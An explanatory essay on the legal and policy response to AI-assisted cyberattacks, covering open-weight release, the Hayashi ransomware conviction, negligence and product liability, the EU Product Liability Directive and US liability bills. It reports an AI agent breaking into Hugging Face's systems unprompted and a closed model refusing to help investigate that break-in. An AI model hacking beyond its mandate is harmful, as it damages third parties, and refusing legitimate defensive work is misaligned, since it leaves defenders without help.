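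The value of delay depends partly on how much harm follows when an ability becomes freely available. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that publishing the weights of Mythos in April would have accelerated cyberattacks without a step change in risk. The argument relied on GLM-5.3 having reached the same level without much visible harm, but Epoch's estimate of the lag does not clearly support the claim that it had reached that level. After a wave of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities in October, Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it. An exploit is only one step in an attack, which is one reason for calm. The Firefox exploits, for example, work only if somebody visits a website that the attacker has prepared. But faster attacks still do harm, because defenders have less time to repair each flaw.

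### The benefits of open models

Any restriction on open models would also have drawbacks for their legitimate users. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' data to another company, and the model's provider cannot suddenly change or discontinue the hospital's copy. Researchers can examine the weights, and AISI uses open models for some of its own safety work. Kapoor and colleagues credit open models with increasing competition, innovation and transparency, with some caveats.

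Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes uses of AI that a commercial provider might never have served. A broadcaster in New Zealand is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with hardly any commercial market. Farmers in East Africa can diagnose a diseased cassava leaf on a phone with no signal. Neither use needs a model that can break into a company's network, so a rule covering only the most dangerous models could leave such projects unaffected.

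The conflict is harder to avoid when defenders want the dangerous ability itself. Z.ai argues that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools instead of depending on a few closed providers. Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2 when a closed model refused to help investigate the July break-in. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both points are plausible, and which matters more probably depends on whether the defender is a technology company or a hospital.

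Staged release is one way to give defenders a head start. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), by Thinking Machines Lab, an American company that publishes open models, calls safe open models public goods but acknowledges that release is irreversible. It proposes choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage, while helping defenders prepare for the next. Partners might test a model first, and paying customers might then use it on the company's servers. If either group found serious problems, the company could still stop before releasing the weights. Z.ai similarly gave security partners early access, but a few weeks of testing cannot reveal everything people will do with a model once they have their own copies.

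## Liability of the user and of the provider

When safeguards fail to prevent an attack, a court can still punish the offender and may be able to order someone to compensate the victim. In October 2024 the Tokyo District Court found Ryuki Hayashi guilty of creating a computer virus with generative AI (AI that produces text, code or pictures). He was the first person in Japan convicted of a crime involving the technology, as Dissent (2024) noted in *In legal first, Japan convicts man of abusing AI to generate ransomware*.

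### A conviction without a victim

Hayashi was a former factory worker from Kawasaki and not a malware expert, according to The Japan Times. In March 2023 he questioned several chatbots and combined their answers into source code. The code was meant to encrypt files and display a demand for cryptocurrency, according to the indictment summarised in Trend Micro's *生成AIでランサムウェアを作成した容疑者の摘発事例を考察* (2024). Protos' *Japanese man sentenced to 3 years after creating crypto ransomware with AI* reports that he said the work took under six hours. He told the police that he wanted to "earn easy money" and thought he "could do anything" with AI.

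He was wrong about that. The police believe he never obtained another program he needed to use the code, and that the code caused no damage. Trend Micro, a security company, calls the case symbolic because a man with no background in IT could create a malicious program. But he resembles the beginners in Talos's logs, whose programs achieved little.

The court could convict him anyway, because in Japan it is a crime to create such a program for use on other people's computers without a legitimate reason, even if nobody runs it. The judge called his motives "selfish" and sentenced him to three years in prison, one year less than prosecutors had requested. The sentence was suspended for four years, so he stays free unless a court revokes the suspension, for example because he reoffends.

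No chatbot provider appears to have reported him. In March 2024, a year after he wrote the code, the police arrested him for allegedly using false identification to get a SIM card, and only then came to suspect him of writing it. They said at the time that there had been very few cases like his. Later cases may be hard to count, because prosecutors have to prove that the defendant made the malware but usually do not have to prove the use of AI.

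### When writing a program is a crime

The main international treaty on computer crime is the Budapest Convention of 2001, which the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025) reprints with its guidance notes. Article 6 requires countries to make it a crime to produce, sell, distribute or possess certain hacking tools, though they may opt out of most of this requirement.

The article sets two main conditions. The program must be "designed or adapted primarily for the purpose of committing" an offence such as breaking into a computer or damaging its data. Its maker must also intend somebody to use it for such an offence. The article expressly excludes tools made for other purposes, such as the authorised testing or protection of a computer system.

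The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* describes how the drafters reached this wording. They wanted to act against the black market in hacking tools before anybody used the tools, much as a 1929 treaty had done with counterfeit money. They considered covering only tools with no legitimate use, but feared that prosecutors could rarely prove this. They also rejected covering every tool and making liability depend on the owner's intent. The condition about a program's main purpose was a compromise, and the drafters expected it to exclude most dual-use tools.

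A script that lists the accounts on a network is therefore unlikely to count, even if an intruder writes it. The intruder commits a crime by breaking in, not by writing the script. A penetration tester's attack program might well meet the first condition, but the tester intends to use it with the owner's permission. A student who writes an encryption program to learn how encryption works meets neither condition. Hayashi's code, by contrast, displayed a ransom demand, which made its purpose hard to dispute.

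A criminal court can judge intent much better than a model can, because it can spend months examining the defendant's messages, bank records and search history, and can question the defendant about them.

In Britain, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to make or supply a program intending somebody to use it to break into or damage a computer. It is also a crime to supply a program believing that somebody is likely to use it this way, which worries some security professionals who publish their tools. Under their guidance, prosecutors should consider whether a tool is widely available through legitimate channels and has a substantial legitimate use.

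These laws hardly affect the provider of a general-purpose model. Such a model is not primarily a tool for computer crime, and the Convention's rule on helping an offender applies only to people who intend the offence to happen. Its rule on companies covers crimes that managers or badly supervised staff commit for the company's benefit, not ransomware that a customer writes for his own profit. Somebody who alters a chatbot to produce malware and sells it to criminals is much more likely to be liable, because the product is designed for crime and the seller intends it to be used that way.

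### Offenders out of reach

In September 2026 an American court sentenced Oleksii Lytvynenko, a Ukrainian lawyer who developed malware for the Conti ransomware group, to four years in prison, according to Paganini (2026) in *Conti Hacker Who Built Malware and Attacked Victims Gets Four-Year Sentence*. Conti had targeted more than 1,000 victims, according to Ahmed (2026) in *Ukrainian Conti Ransomware Member Gets 4 Years in US Prison*. The reported case did not involve AI, but it shows that being abroad does not always protect an offender. It also shows how long justice can take, since Conti had shut down more than four years before the sentence.

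A long prison sentence deters people only if they think they might serve it. If one offender in a hundred (an invented figure) went to prison for four years, offenders would serve an average of about 15 days each. The real chance of prison is surely very small for a careful criminal in a country that does not extradite its citizens. For hackers working for a government, such as the members of the espionage groups in Anthropic's reports, it may be close to zero as long as they stay in their own country.

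When creating malware is itself a crime, the police can act before an attack, as they did with Hayashi, but they first have to learn that the malware exists. A provider's logs could help, and the Convention gives investigators powers to preserve and collect electronic evidence. Those powers are of little use if the provider kept no logs or the offender ran an open-weight model at home.

Criminal law also does little to compensate victims. Even if the police catch the person who attacked the dentist's office, the ransom may be gone and the attacker may have no money. The dentist's lawyer would want to know whether the model's provider could be made to pay.

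### Negligence

In most common-law countries, a person who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it by acting unreasonably, and so caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. The dentist would find each of these hard to prove.

Courts generally do not expect people to protect strangers from other people's crimes. OpenAI relies on this principle in what is probably the closest parallel to the dentist's case, a lawsuit in a Florida federal court over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The woman suing OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The dentist could answer that the provider's model wrote the program that did the damage, so the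 provider did more than fail to intervene.

The dentist must next show that the provider was careless. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand gave a famous test for this, under which leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. For a precaution that only reduces the risk, the right-hand side should be the loss it prevents. Suppose a better filter would cost a provider and its legitimate users 3 million euros a year and prevent 100 attacks that each cause 40,000 euros of harm. It would prevent 4 million euros of harm, so leaving it out is careless. But if half of the attackers would get the same help from another model, the filter would prevent only 2 million euros of harm, and the provider can reasonably leave it out.

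Alternatives to the provider's model also weaken the argument on causation. The dentist normally has to show that the attack would probably not have happened without the provider's carelessness. If nothing else distinguishes one attack from another, then

probability that the model made the difference = (A − N) ÷ A

where A is the number of attacks by criminals who used the model, and N is the number they would have carried out anyway. If A is 100 and N is 60, the probability is 40 percent. Every one of the 100 victims would then lose in court, although the model caused 40 of the attacks. If N is 40, the probability is 60 percent and all 100 would win, including the 40 who would have been attacked anyway.

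Evidence about the particular attacker can change this. Anthropic judged that the British ransomware seller could not have written the difficult parts without Claude, which would greatly help a victim's claim against the provider. Evidence that a skilled programmer had only saved a week's work would help the provider's defence. California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. In *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, Ayanian expects the pending negligence claims against chatbot makers to depend on causation and the facts of each case.

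Even a provider that clearly contributed to the harm could argue that the criminal's decision broke the chain of causation. A deliberate crime often breaks it, but not always. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, a third person's act does not excuse a defendant if the likelihood of that act is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. For instance, a landlord who leaves the front door of a block of flats without a lock has a weak defence in blaming the burglar, because the lock is meant to keep burglars out. A filter against malware is likewise meant to stop criminals. So if the dentist can prove that the provider owed her a duty and that its filter was careless, the criminal's decision is a weak defence for the provider.

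Finally, courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses. Most ransomware victims lose money and data but suffer no physical injury, so some claims would fail on this ground alone.

### Product liability

Under strict product liability, the victim need only prove that a defect in the product caused the harm, not that the maker was careless. The maker is usually responsible for harm from foreseeable misuse as well as proper use, but can raise unforeseeable misuse as a defence.

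American courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. Ayanian notes that they have typically treated software as a service. But in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a 2025 case, a federal court in Florida treated Character Technologies' chatbot as a product for claims about specific design features, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In the cases against it, OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a "software-based service".

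Under one common test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. This test is hard to apply to malware, because the criminal received the working ransomware they expected, and the dentist was not a customer and had no expectations of the chatbot.

Another test is whether the maker could feasibly have used a safer design. National Law Review suggests that this test may not suit chatbots, since no programmer wrote the particular answer that caused the harm and even the developers cannot say exactly why a model produced it. The difficulty seems smaller for malware, because a filter is separate software and an expert witness could test whether a stricter one would have blocked the request and how many honest requests it would also have blocked.

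### "Unforeseeable use" in *Raine v. OpenAI*

The best-known example of the misuse defence comes from a lawsuit against OpenAI. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued that August, arguing, among other things, that ChatGPT was a defective product. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It attributed the harm, to the extent that anything could be called a cause, to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as Booth (2025) reported in *ChatGPT firm blames boy’s suicide on ‘misuse’ of its technology*. OpenAI also pointed out that its terms prohibited asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm.

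The prohibition helps OpenAI argue that the use was unauthorised, but it tends to undermine the claim that it was unforeseeable. OpenAI could reply that it foresaw such questions in general but not this particular course of events. Defendants also tend to plead every available defence at the start to avoid losing any, so OpenAI's answer does not show how much it will rely on each.

In February 2026, the Superior Court in San Francisco coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, which allege psychological harm to users and, in some cases, their deaths. No court had decided the main questions when National Law Review wrote about the litigation in May. One is whether OpenAI can rely on Section 230, an American law that protects online services from claims over content that other people supply. More suits have followed, including one by a Canadian mother over her daughter's death, according to Law360's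 *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*.

In a malware case, it would be a poor defence for the provider to argue that the use was unforeseeable, because providers forbid malware by name and publish reports about customers who wrote it. The terms of use would not help the provider much either, because the victim never agreed to them and did not misuse anything.

The dentist's claim is harder in other respects. The dentist usually cannot tell which model wrote the ransomware, or whether any did, whereas the Raine family knew which chatbot was involved and could put the conversations before the court. The dentist's loss also involved a crime by someone else, while in *Raine* no such crime came between the chatbot's answers and the harm.

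### The new European rules

Victims in the EU will soon be able to rely on the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Under a wording corrected in May, it applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Older products stay under the previous rules, although one that is substantially updated can count as new.

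The Directive defines software as a product, which avoids much of the American argument over whether software is a product or a service. It makes the manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defect, without proof of carelessness. A business that puts its own name on a product is a manufacturer too, so the shop with the customer-service chatbot could be liable alongside the company that made the model.

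A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's "reasonably foreseeable use". The European Commission's 2022 proposal said "reasonably foreseeable use and misuse" (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*), but the final text omits "and misuse".

The preamble widens the difference. In the text adopted by the Council of the European Union, reasonably foreseeable use includes the intended use, the ordinary use, and any use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Writing ransomware for extortion is predictable but not lawful. The AI Act's definition of foreseeable misuse is not limited to lawful behaviour, so the same act can be foreseeable misuse under the AI Act and fall outside foreseeable use under another EU law.

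This does not settle the matter, because a preamble helps judges interpret a law but is not itself a rule, and this passage explains when a court may presume a defect after an obvious malfunction. The list of circumstances is also open-ended, so a judge could decide that people are entitled to expect a chatbot not to provide working ransomware, even if asking for it is not a "use" in this sense. But a provider's lawyers would certainly quote the word "lawful", and on the present text they would have the stronger argument.

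The Directive helps victims much more once they have established a defect. Under Article 13, a third party's act that also contributed to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. If a burglar gets in through a faulty electronic lock, the lock's maker cannot deduct the burglar's share from the compensation it owes. So the criminal's part in a ransomware attack matters mainly when a court decides whether the chatbot was defective.

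Victims also get help proving their claims. If a claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant documents, and it presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to do so. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect or its causal role is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions, but it cannot limit its liability to the victim by contract.

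None of this reveals which company to sue, and many ransomware victims have suffered the wrong kind of loss. Only natural persons can claim, and the Directive excludes data used for professional purposes and property used exclusively for them:

| Loss after a ransomware attack | Covered if a defective model caused it? |
|---|---|
| The dentist's patient records | No, because they are professional data |
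| A company's lost income | No, because the company is not a natural person |
| A family's private photographs | Yes |
| Injury to a patient whose treatment the attack delayed | Yes, though the causal link may be hard to prove |

European Union law thus gives the family with the lost photographs a better claim than the dentist, whose losses are probably much larger. The dentist can still sue under national law, for example for negligence. The Commission proposed a second directive in 2022 to make such claims easier when they involve AI, but withdrew it in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law.

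In October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued about bringing back AI liability rules, as Stanciuc (2026) describes in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

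The charger is a good comparison for a chatbot that harms the person using it properly, but a poor one for malware, where the product does what its user wants and harms someone else. Kokalari's reply is also incomplete, because the AI Act lets regulators fine a provider but the fine does not compensate the dentist for the lost files.

### Proposals in the US Congress

On 30 September 2026, prompted by the break-in at Hugging Face, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Several senators from both parties said the makers and users of advanced models should face civil and criminal liability when people misuse the models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks. The subcommittee's Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, summed up the principle as "if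 you break it, you pay for it", Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have since introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Its prospects are uncertain. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's call for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. In the House, a Democrat has circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

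Hawley's principle is easiest to apply when a company's own agent breaks into someone's computer without being told to, as happened at Hugging Face. Existing law may already offer some remedies in such cases, and the incident has led to lawsuits against OpenAI. In a misuse case, "you" could mean the criminal, the provider or both. A criminal who directs an agent to attack a company is already guilty of hacking, so the principle would mainly change the developer's liability. A law about hacking by agents would also fit an attack like JADEPUFFER, in which the agent ran the break-in, better than one in which a chatbot wrote some code and a person did the rest.

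Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has floated a narrower idea that would apply to companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. This would concentrate liability on the providers of the most capable models. Criminals have the fewest substitutes for these models, so the argument for causation is strongest there.

### Should providers pay?

The usual economic argument for provider liability is that a company takes more care if it has to pay for the harm it could have prevented. A provider decides how much to spend on filters and when to release a model, but at present the victim of a successful ransomware attack bears almost all the cost. Liability could also work where regulators are short of staff, as the AI Office is, because any victim with a lawyer can bring a claim and may obtain internal documents that a regulator never asked for.

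Holding providers liable would also spread losses. If a provider with 50 million paying customers had to compensate 1,000 victims for 40,000 euros each, the total of 40 million euros would come to 80 cents per customer. A dental practice that had to bear its 40,000-euro loss alone might not survive. But spreading losses is an argument for insurance as much as for liability. Many businesses can already insure against cyberattacks, and an insurer pays without first establishing which model wrote the malware.

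Opponents of provider liability fear that providers would refuse too many legitimate requests. The provider would pay for the harm from a bad answer but receive only a small part of the benefit from a good one. For example, the answer to a security question might be worth 50 euros to the person asking and earn the provider 5 cents. If the answer has a one in 100,000 chance of leading to a 40,000-euro claim, the expected cost is 40 cents. The answer is well worth giving, but the provider would lose money on it and might refuse. It could raise its price to cover the risk or check who its customers are, but both would be hardest on students and small security firms.

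A second objection to provider liability is that courts would often blame the wrong party, because investigators rarely know which model an attacker used or whether it made a difference. If courts required strict proof of causation, they would avoid this by dismissing most claims, but companies would then have little incentive to prevent misuse, and victims would receive little money. A looser standard would compensate more victims, but some providers would have to pay for attacks that would have happened without their models.

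The problem is worst for open-weight models. A developer that gives its model away has no subscription income to pay claims with and no control over the copies. If every crime committed with a copy could lead to a lawsuit, a cautious company would stop publishing weights.

The EU's Directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* explains that the exemption is meant to avoid hampering innovation and research. It protects a volunteer or a university project more clearly than a company that publishes weights to attract business, since the Directive can treat even a free product as commercial. The Directive does not settle whether such a company's model was defective if a criminal removed its refusals. The company might argue that the model was safe until then, while the victim could answer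 that refusals anyone can easily remove were a defect from the start.

These objections are strongest against strict liability for whatever criminals do with a model. They are weaker against liability for carelessness that a court can identify, such as failing to fix a weakness that researchers have reported and competitors have fixed. In such a case, the provider clearly could have foreseen the misuse, the cost of the repair is known, and the repair may affect honest users little. For open-weight models, the court could ask what testing and precautions were reasonable before release.

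A victim would still have to show that the weakness contributed to the attack. The law can make that easier by requiring providers to keep and disclose records, though the model's other users would lose some privacy. Without such records, the victim is unlikely to recover anything from a provider, however careless it was.
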